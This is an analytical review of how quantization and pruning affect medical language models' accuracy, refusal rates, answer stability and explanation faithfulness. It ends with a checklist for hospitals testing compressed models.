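GPTQ, which Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022) introduced in *GPTQ*, adjusts its rounding to preserve each layer's output. Let W be a layer's weights, Ŵ the rounded weights and X the inputs that reach the layer while the model reads some sample text. GPTQ looks for the Ŵ that minimizes

‖WX − ŴX‖²

It works through the weights one column at a time. After rounding weight q, it adjusts each weight j that it hasn't rounded yet, to cancel as much of the error as possible:

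change in wⱼ = −(w_q − rounded w_q) × [H⁻¹]ⱼq / [H⁻¹]qq, where H = 2XXᵀ

H measures how strongly the inputs vary together. Suppose weights must be rounded to multiples of 0.1, two weights are 0.34 and 0.53, and their inputs are almost always equal. When both inputs are 1, the output is 0.87. Rounding each weight separately gives 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, an error of 0.07. GPTQ rounds the first weight to 0.3, adds the lost 0.04 to the second, and rounds the resulting 0.57 to 0.6. The output is then 0.9, an error of 0.03. If the two inputs were unrelated, GPTQ would not adjust the second weight before rounding it.

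The adjustments therefore depend on the sample text. Twagirayezu and Mitra used 128 samples from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, so GPTQ tuned the rounding to encyclopedia prose. The process takes little compute. Frantar and colleagues quantized a 175-billion-parameter model in about four hours on one graphics card.

### Exam scores at 8 and 4 bits

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B are general-purpose models, while BioMistral 7B, Meditron 7B and Med42 8B have extra medical training. The table gives the accuracy of all five, in percent, on four-option questions from MedQA and MedMCQA and on Med-HALT, a hallucination test in which the model judges whether a suggested answer is right.

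| Model | MedQA, 16-bit | MedQA, 4-bit | MedMCQA, 16-bit | MedMCQA, 4-bit | Med-HALT, 16-bit | Med-HALT, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.3 | 53.1 | 17.8 | 15.8 | 52.9 | 52.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.6 | 58.9 | 29.7 | 29.2 | 61.3 | 61.3 |
| BioMistral 7B | 41.0 | 41.3 | 21.3 | 17.1 | 51.5 | 51.8 |
| Meditron 7B | 27.7 | 27.7 | 59.0 | 59.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Med42 8B | 61.0 | 56.9 | 27.2 | 26.0 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
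| Guessing | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50 |

At 8 bits, no score on these tests fell by more than 0.4 percentage points. At 4 bits, BioMistral's MedMCQA score fell by 19.7% in relative terms. Twagirayezu and Mitra conclude that medical training doesn't protect a model from the effects of compression.

But BioMistral and Llama both scored below random guessing on that test before quantization. With 1,000 questions, the margin of error is under 3 points, so chance can't explain either score. A fault in the prompts, the answer key or the software that extracts the answers is more likely than a lack of medical knowledge. In the DRAG experiments, a Llama model with only 3 billion parameters scored 52.7% on MedMCQA with an ordinary retrieval system. BioMistral's fall from 21.3% to 17.1% is therefore poor evidence that it lost medical knowledge.

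Meditron's apparent stability is no more informative. It scored 27.7% on MedQA and exactly 50.0% on Med-HALT at all three precisions. Half the suggested answers in Med-HALT are right, so a model that gives the same answer to every question would score 50.0%, and rounding couldn't lower that score.

The claim that broad knowledge suffers more than focused reasoning has the same weakness, because it depends on MedMCQA. Twagirayezu and Mitra say four of five models support it, but one of those four, Meditron, didn't change on either test.

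The MedQA results for the other four models are more credible because all four scored well above chance. Quantizing to 4 bits lowered the scores of Llama and Qwen by less than a point each and Med42's by 4.1 points, but did not lower BioMistral's.

### Where 8 bits did worse than 4

Twagirayezu and Mitra's claim that 8-bit GPTQ is universally safe may hold for their models and method, but 8-bit storage has failed badly elsewhere. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) asked open models 1,664 questions about the records of 183 patients at breast cancer clinics and screenings. The table shows percent accuracy for some of the models.

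| Model | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 91.1 | 91.5 | 85.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.9 | 79.3 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 95.1 | 94.5 | 94.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 95.3 | 65.1 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 70B | 94.8 | 11.2 | 81.3 |

An 8-bit format can store everything a 4-bit one can, so the two largest models probably collapsed at 8 bits because of the quantization method or its software. A hospital using either 8-bit model would be affected whatever the cause. The two smallest models behaved as expected, with no real loss at 8 bits and a drop of 6 or 7 points at 4 bits.

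Losses at 4 bits can be much larger. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, a study of emergency triage, reports that Qwen3 8B sorted 68.9% of handbook cases correctly at 16 bits and 43.1% at 4 bits.

### Emergency cases

Twagirayezu and Mitra used 150 conversations from HealthBench to test what exam questions don't, such as whether a model tells someone with chest pain to call an ambulance. Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria for a good reply. The researchers included only Llama, Qwen and Med42, because the other two models couldn't hold a conversation.

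Quantizing Qwen to 4 bits lowered its overall score only slightly, from 23.6% to 22.9%, but lowered its score on emergencies from 28.9% to 21.2%, a relative loss of 26.8%. Twagirayezu and Mitra suggest that compression may do disproportionate harm in high-risk situations, though they call the result preliminary.

With only 19 emergencies, the margin of error on Qwen's original score runs from 9% to 49%, so a 7.7-point drop could easily be chance. The other two models don't show the pattern. Med42 lost half a point on emergencies, and Llama lost 1.3 points on them while its overall score fell from 49.4% to 38.0%.

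Llama's overall loss is too large to dismiss as sampling error, but each model graded its own replies, so the 4-bit Llama may have written worse replies or become a harsher or less competent grader. Med42's score rose from 30.0% to 32.8% at 4 bits, which Twagirayezu and Mitra attribute to self-grading. Using one fixed model to grade every version would separate changes in the replies from changes in the grading.

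### Thirty fewer refusals

The refusal test used 450 harmful medical requests from MedSafetyBench, 50 for each of nine principles of medical ethics. At 4 bits, Qwen's refusal rate fell from 37.3% (168 requests) to 30.7% (138 requests), a relative loss of 17.8%. The attack success rate rose from 62.7% to 69.3%.

Even if the two runs are treated as separate samples, the margin of error on the difference is about 6 points, so Qwen's loss is just large enough to distinguish from chance. Meditron had the largest relative loss in the study, 28.3%, but its refusal rate fell only from 10.2% to 7.3%, or 13 requests, which is within that margin.

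Refusal rates depended far more on the choice of model than on the number of bits. At 16 bits, they ranged from 10.2% to 74.9% across models. Meditron and BioMistral, medical models without instruction training, had the two lowest rates.

Software counted the refusals by looking for certain keywords, so it could miss a refusal in unfamiliar wording. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, found that this can distort the results. For a 4-bit version of Mistral 7B, the refusal rates from keywords and from a language-model judge differed by 65 points. The quantized models that lost the most refusals also worded the openings of their refusals in more varied ways, which a keyword list handles badly. Some of Qwen's 30 missing refusals could therefore be refusals that the software didn't recognize.

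Kadadekar's results still make a real loss of refusals plausible. The June 2026 study tested six general-purpose models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In seven of eleven 4-bit versions made with GPTQ or AWQ, the refusal rate fell by more than 10 points, while answers stayed about as close to the reference answers as before. Llama 3.2 1B lost 68 points with GPTQ, and Mistral 7B lost 12. By the judge's count, the largest change with GPTQ was 51 points. Another 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, changed the judge's count by less than 3 points in all six models, so the number of bits alone doesn't determine the damage.

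Lu and colleagues also compared two methods, GPTQ and AWQ, for quantizing Llama 2 13B, a 2023 model, to 4 bits. The model's general knowledge held up with both. Its accuracy on deliberately misleading rewordings dropped by more than 10% with GPTQ, but AWQ preserved it.

### Two attempted repairs

Twagirayezu and Mitra tried two ways to recover the accuracy lost at 4 bits. They reran GPTQ with MedQA training questions instead of the Wikipedia text, and separately used QLoRA to fine-tune the 4-bit models on 1,000 MedQA questions. The table gives accuracy in percent.

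| Model | MedQA, 4-bit | New sample text | Fine-tuned | MedMCQA, 4-bit | New sample text | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.1 | 26.9 | 50.8 | 15.8 | 14.9 | 36.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.9 | 59.4 | 53.9 | 29.2 | 30.6 | 35.3 |
| BioMistral 7B | 41.3 | 39.1 | 31.2 | 17.1 | 23.5 | 30.5 |
| Meditron 7B | 27.7 | 27.8 | 27.6 | 59.0 | 52.7 | 56.3 |
| Med42 8B | 56.9 | 26.6 | 45.2 | 26.0 | 56.1 | 27.5 |

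They conclude that both repairs improve MedMCQA scores but lower MedQA scores. Fine-tuning did this in four of the five models, but the new sample text did so in only two, BioMistral and Med42. With the new text, Llama got worse on both tests and Qwen got slightly better on both.

Strangely, MedQA material hurt scores on MedQA but helped scores on MedMCQA. With the new sample text, Med42 fell almost to guessing on MedQA while its MedMCQA score more than doubled, which made its results very similar to Meditron's. This could happen if one letter were marked as the right answer to about 59% of the MedMCQA sample. A model that always chose that letter would score 59%, and a model that always chose any other letter would average about 14%, close to Llama's 14.9%. Counting how often each model chose each letter would confirm or rule this out. If this explanation is right, some of the models that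 appear to recover on MedMCQA are actually breaking down.

### How answers change while accuracy stays level

Qwen's MedQA score fell by 0.7 points at 4 bits, a net loss of about nine correct answers, but its answers could have changed on many more questions. Suppose a model answers 500 of 1,000 test questions correctly before compression.

| Before compression | After compression | Questions |
|---|---|---|
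| Right | Right | 455 |
| Right | Wrong | 45 |
| Wrong | Right | 45 |
| Wrong | Wrong in a different way | 35 |
| Wrong | Same wrong answer | 420 |

Suppose a model answers 500 of 1,000 questions correctly both before and after compression, but 125 of its answers change: 45 from right to wrong, 45 from wrong to right, and 35 from one wrong answer to another. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) call the first two kinds of change flips, so this model has 90 flips, or 9%. These invented rates resemble their measurements for Llama 2 7B on a general-knowledge test, where 4-bit GPTQ quantization changed 9.3% of the right answers and 15.3% of the wrong ones. Across the six quantization methods they tested, accuracy changed by at most about 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. GPTQ at 8 bits caused almost no flips.

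The gains and losses balance even though a four-option question has three wrong answers and only one right one. Dutta and colleagues attribute this to the gap in probability between a model's two most probable options. A little rounding noise can swap two metformin options with probabilities of 0.41 and 0.39, but it almost never swaps options with probabilities of 0.80 and 0.10. Wrong answers tend to have smaller gaps, so they change more often, and the runner-up is right more often than a random option would be.

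Flips matter to a hospital because its staff learn which questions a model handles well. If a doctor has checked the 16-bit model's advice on metformin, and metformin is among the 45 questions that got worse, the 45 that improved don't help that doctor. Flips also occur in newer models. *Before the Flip* (Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) counted 265 flips among a 4-bit model's 9,000 answers about images, though the model's accuracy hardly changed.

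### Explanations that lose their evidence

A compressed model can also give the same answer as the original but justify it differently. *When Quantization Preserves Accuracy but Not Evidence* (Kim, Kim and Goebel, 2026) describes a question about a man with advanced pancreatic cancer who has tingling and stabbing pain despite taking morphine. The original and quantized models both chose to add drugs for nerve pain and raise the morphine dose. The original reasoned that this kind of pain despite morphine suggests nerve damage. The quantized model added that the morphine and a laxative might have contributed to the nerve pain, which nothing in the case supports.

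Their September 2026 experiments used four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and a harsher format than GPTQ's. The format stores the weights, the intermediate results and the model's memory of earlier text in 4 bits. To test an explanation, the researchers removed any direct mention of the chosen option and asked the same model to work out its answer from the rest. The table gives averages for MedExpQA, the test with the largest changes.

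| | Original | Ordinary quantization | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 31.8% | 36.8% | 31.5% |
| Same answer as the original | 100% | 48.7% | 79.5% |
| Answer recoverable from the explanation | 90.4% | 56.5% | 88.5% |

Ordinary quantization raised accuracy but changed more than half of the answers, and many of the explanations no longer supported their answers. The damage was slight on the other two tests, where recoverable answers fell by 2 to 4 points.

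The remedy treats the original model as a teacher for its own quantized copy. The ordinary method already penalizes differences between the two models' next-word probabilities, but most of that penalty falls on everyday words. In one check, clinical terms made up 22% of the words and received 16% of the penalty. So the researchers quantize the model twice:

1. They quantize it in the ordinary way to see what goes wrong.
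2. The original model explains its answers to a pool of 128 practice questions, and they keep only the explanations of correct answers.
3. A larger model picks out phrases that might be evidence. The researchers keep a phrase if it makes the original model favor its answer, and note which phrases have less effect on the quantized copy.
4. They quantize the original again with two extra penalties:

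loss = ordinary loss + 0.1 × evidence loss + 0.1 × recovery loss

The evidence loss is the KL divergence between the two versions' next-word probabilities, computed only on the weakened phrases. The recovery loss is the KL divergence between their probabilities for the answer options when each is given a piece of evidence. The finished model needs no more computing resources to run than an ordinary quantized one.

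The remedy restored most of the explanations' support for the answers, but so did simpler versions of it. With Llama 3 8B, answers were recoverable 99.2% of the time with the full method, 97.9% with randomly chosen phrases and 49.1% with ordinary quantization. Selecting the evidence carefully therefore seems to add little on this measure. When both quantized versions gave the same answer as the original model, the remedy also kept about 5 percentage points more of the original's clinical claims, as judged by GPT-5.4.

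Staying faithful to the original model is useful only to the extent that the original is good. These models answered about a third of the MedExpQA questions correctly, and the remedy eliminated the accidental gain in accuracy. If distillation has already damaged a student model's explanations, applying the remedy would mean trying to preserve that damage.

### Pruned models and factual errors

Yamaguchi, Palucha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Utility and Factual Reliability of Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Models*, tested pruning on models that split many of their layers into dozens of small networks called experts. A router sends each token to a few of them, which saves computing time, but every expert has to stay in memory. The researchers ran 128 biomedical examples through each model, scored the experts and deleted the lowest scorers. One of the better scores is the average, over the tokens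 an expert handles, of

router's weight for the expert × size of the expert's output

In the July 2026 results, removing half the experts this way usually did little harm to performance on biomedical tasks. Qwen3.6 35B, which has 256 experts per layer, kept nearly all of its ability to write biomedical text.

GPT-OSS 20B has only 32 experts per layer and fared worse. With half of them removed, it kept 96.9% of its average score on biomedical writing tasks, and the word overlap between its summaries and reference summaries didn't fall. Yet 17.3% of its summaries of related research contained unsupported claims, compared with 10.5% when 37.5% of its experts were removed. The writing scores would not have alerted a hospital to this problem, but the model also lost at least 9% of its accuracy on multiple-choice medical questions.

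Small errors can appear earlier. With a quarter of its experts removed, Qwen3 30B changed a measurement from 3.8 ng/ml to 3.8 mg/ml, a millionfold error, and only one of three language-model judges detected it. This is a single example, and an unpruned model might make the same mistake.

Shorter summaries can hide the damage from pruning. After pruning removed 75% of Qwen3.6's experts, its summaries shrank from about 205 words to 97. Judges comparing them with the original model's summaries found fewer false claims, because the shorter summaries made fewer claims overall. But the share of summaries with at least one unsupported claim rose from 11.9% at 50% pruning to 17.9% at 75%.

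Pruning with biomedical examples also removes experts used for other subjects. GPT-OSS lost 32.4% of its general ability when the researchers removed an eighth of its experts. A ward assistant that also drafts letters or does arithmetic would need separate tests on those tasks.

Deleting individual weights carries a different risk, which is that it can make a model's answers more stereotyped. Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, gave general-purpose models questions about people that lacked the information needed to answer, so the correct answer was "unknown". With half its weights removed, Mistral 7B predicted ordinary text almost as well as before, but the share of its answers that followed a stereotype rose from 28% to 52%. Gemma 2 9B showed no such rise with half its weights removed, but with 70% removed it chose "unknown" 34% of the time, down from 93%. The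 pruning did not make the models smaller on disk or faster on the test computer, because the software kept the deleted weights as zeros.

### Testing the model the hospital will run

A hospital needs to compare the exact compressed model with its 16-bit original, question by question. If its graphics cards can't hold the original, it can run that version elsewhere on test questions that contain no patient data. These checks follow from the failures above:

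1. Record the model version, quantization method, number of bits, sample text, software and chat template, and repeat the tests when any of them changes. Saukkoriipi and colleagues recorded the exact version identifier of every model they ran.
2. Make sure the original scores well above guessing on each test, and count how often it gives each letter. Otherwise a stable score may mean nothing.
3. Count flips as well as accuracy, and have a clinician review every answer that went from right to wrong. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes a useful control, which is to rerun the uncompressed model with different batch sizes and see how many answers change with no compression at all.
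4. Test harmful requests and legitimate questions about dangerous subjects together. Someone should read a sample of the replies, including all those that changed, because a keyword count can miss a reworded refusal.
5. Collect enough emergencies and rare cases. For a score near 50%, the margin of error is about 22 points with 19 cases and 5 points with 400.
6. Use the same external grader for both versions, and check explanations even when the answer is unchanged. Software can compare every number and unit in a summary with the source.
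7. Ask important questions in two wordings. In the Finnish study, even the uncompressed Llama 3.1 70B gave a right answer to one wording and a clinically significant error to the other in 16 of 1,664 cases.
8. Run the tests through the whole system, with its real retriever and prompts. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) reports that on 200 radiology questions, evidence written by clinicians cut high-risk errors from 12.0% to 2.6%, while ordinary retrieval didn't match that improvement. A compressed model that passes with perfect evidence could still fail with the documents it will actually receive.
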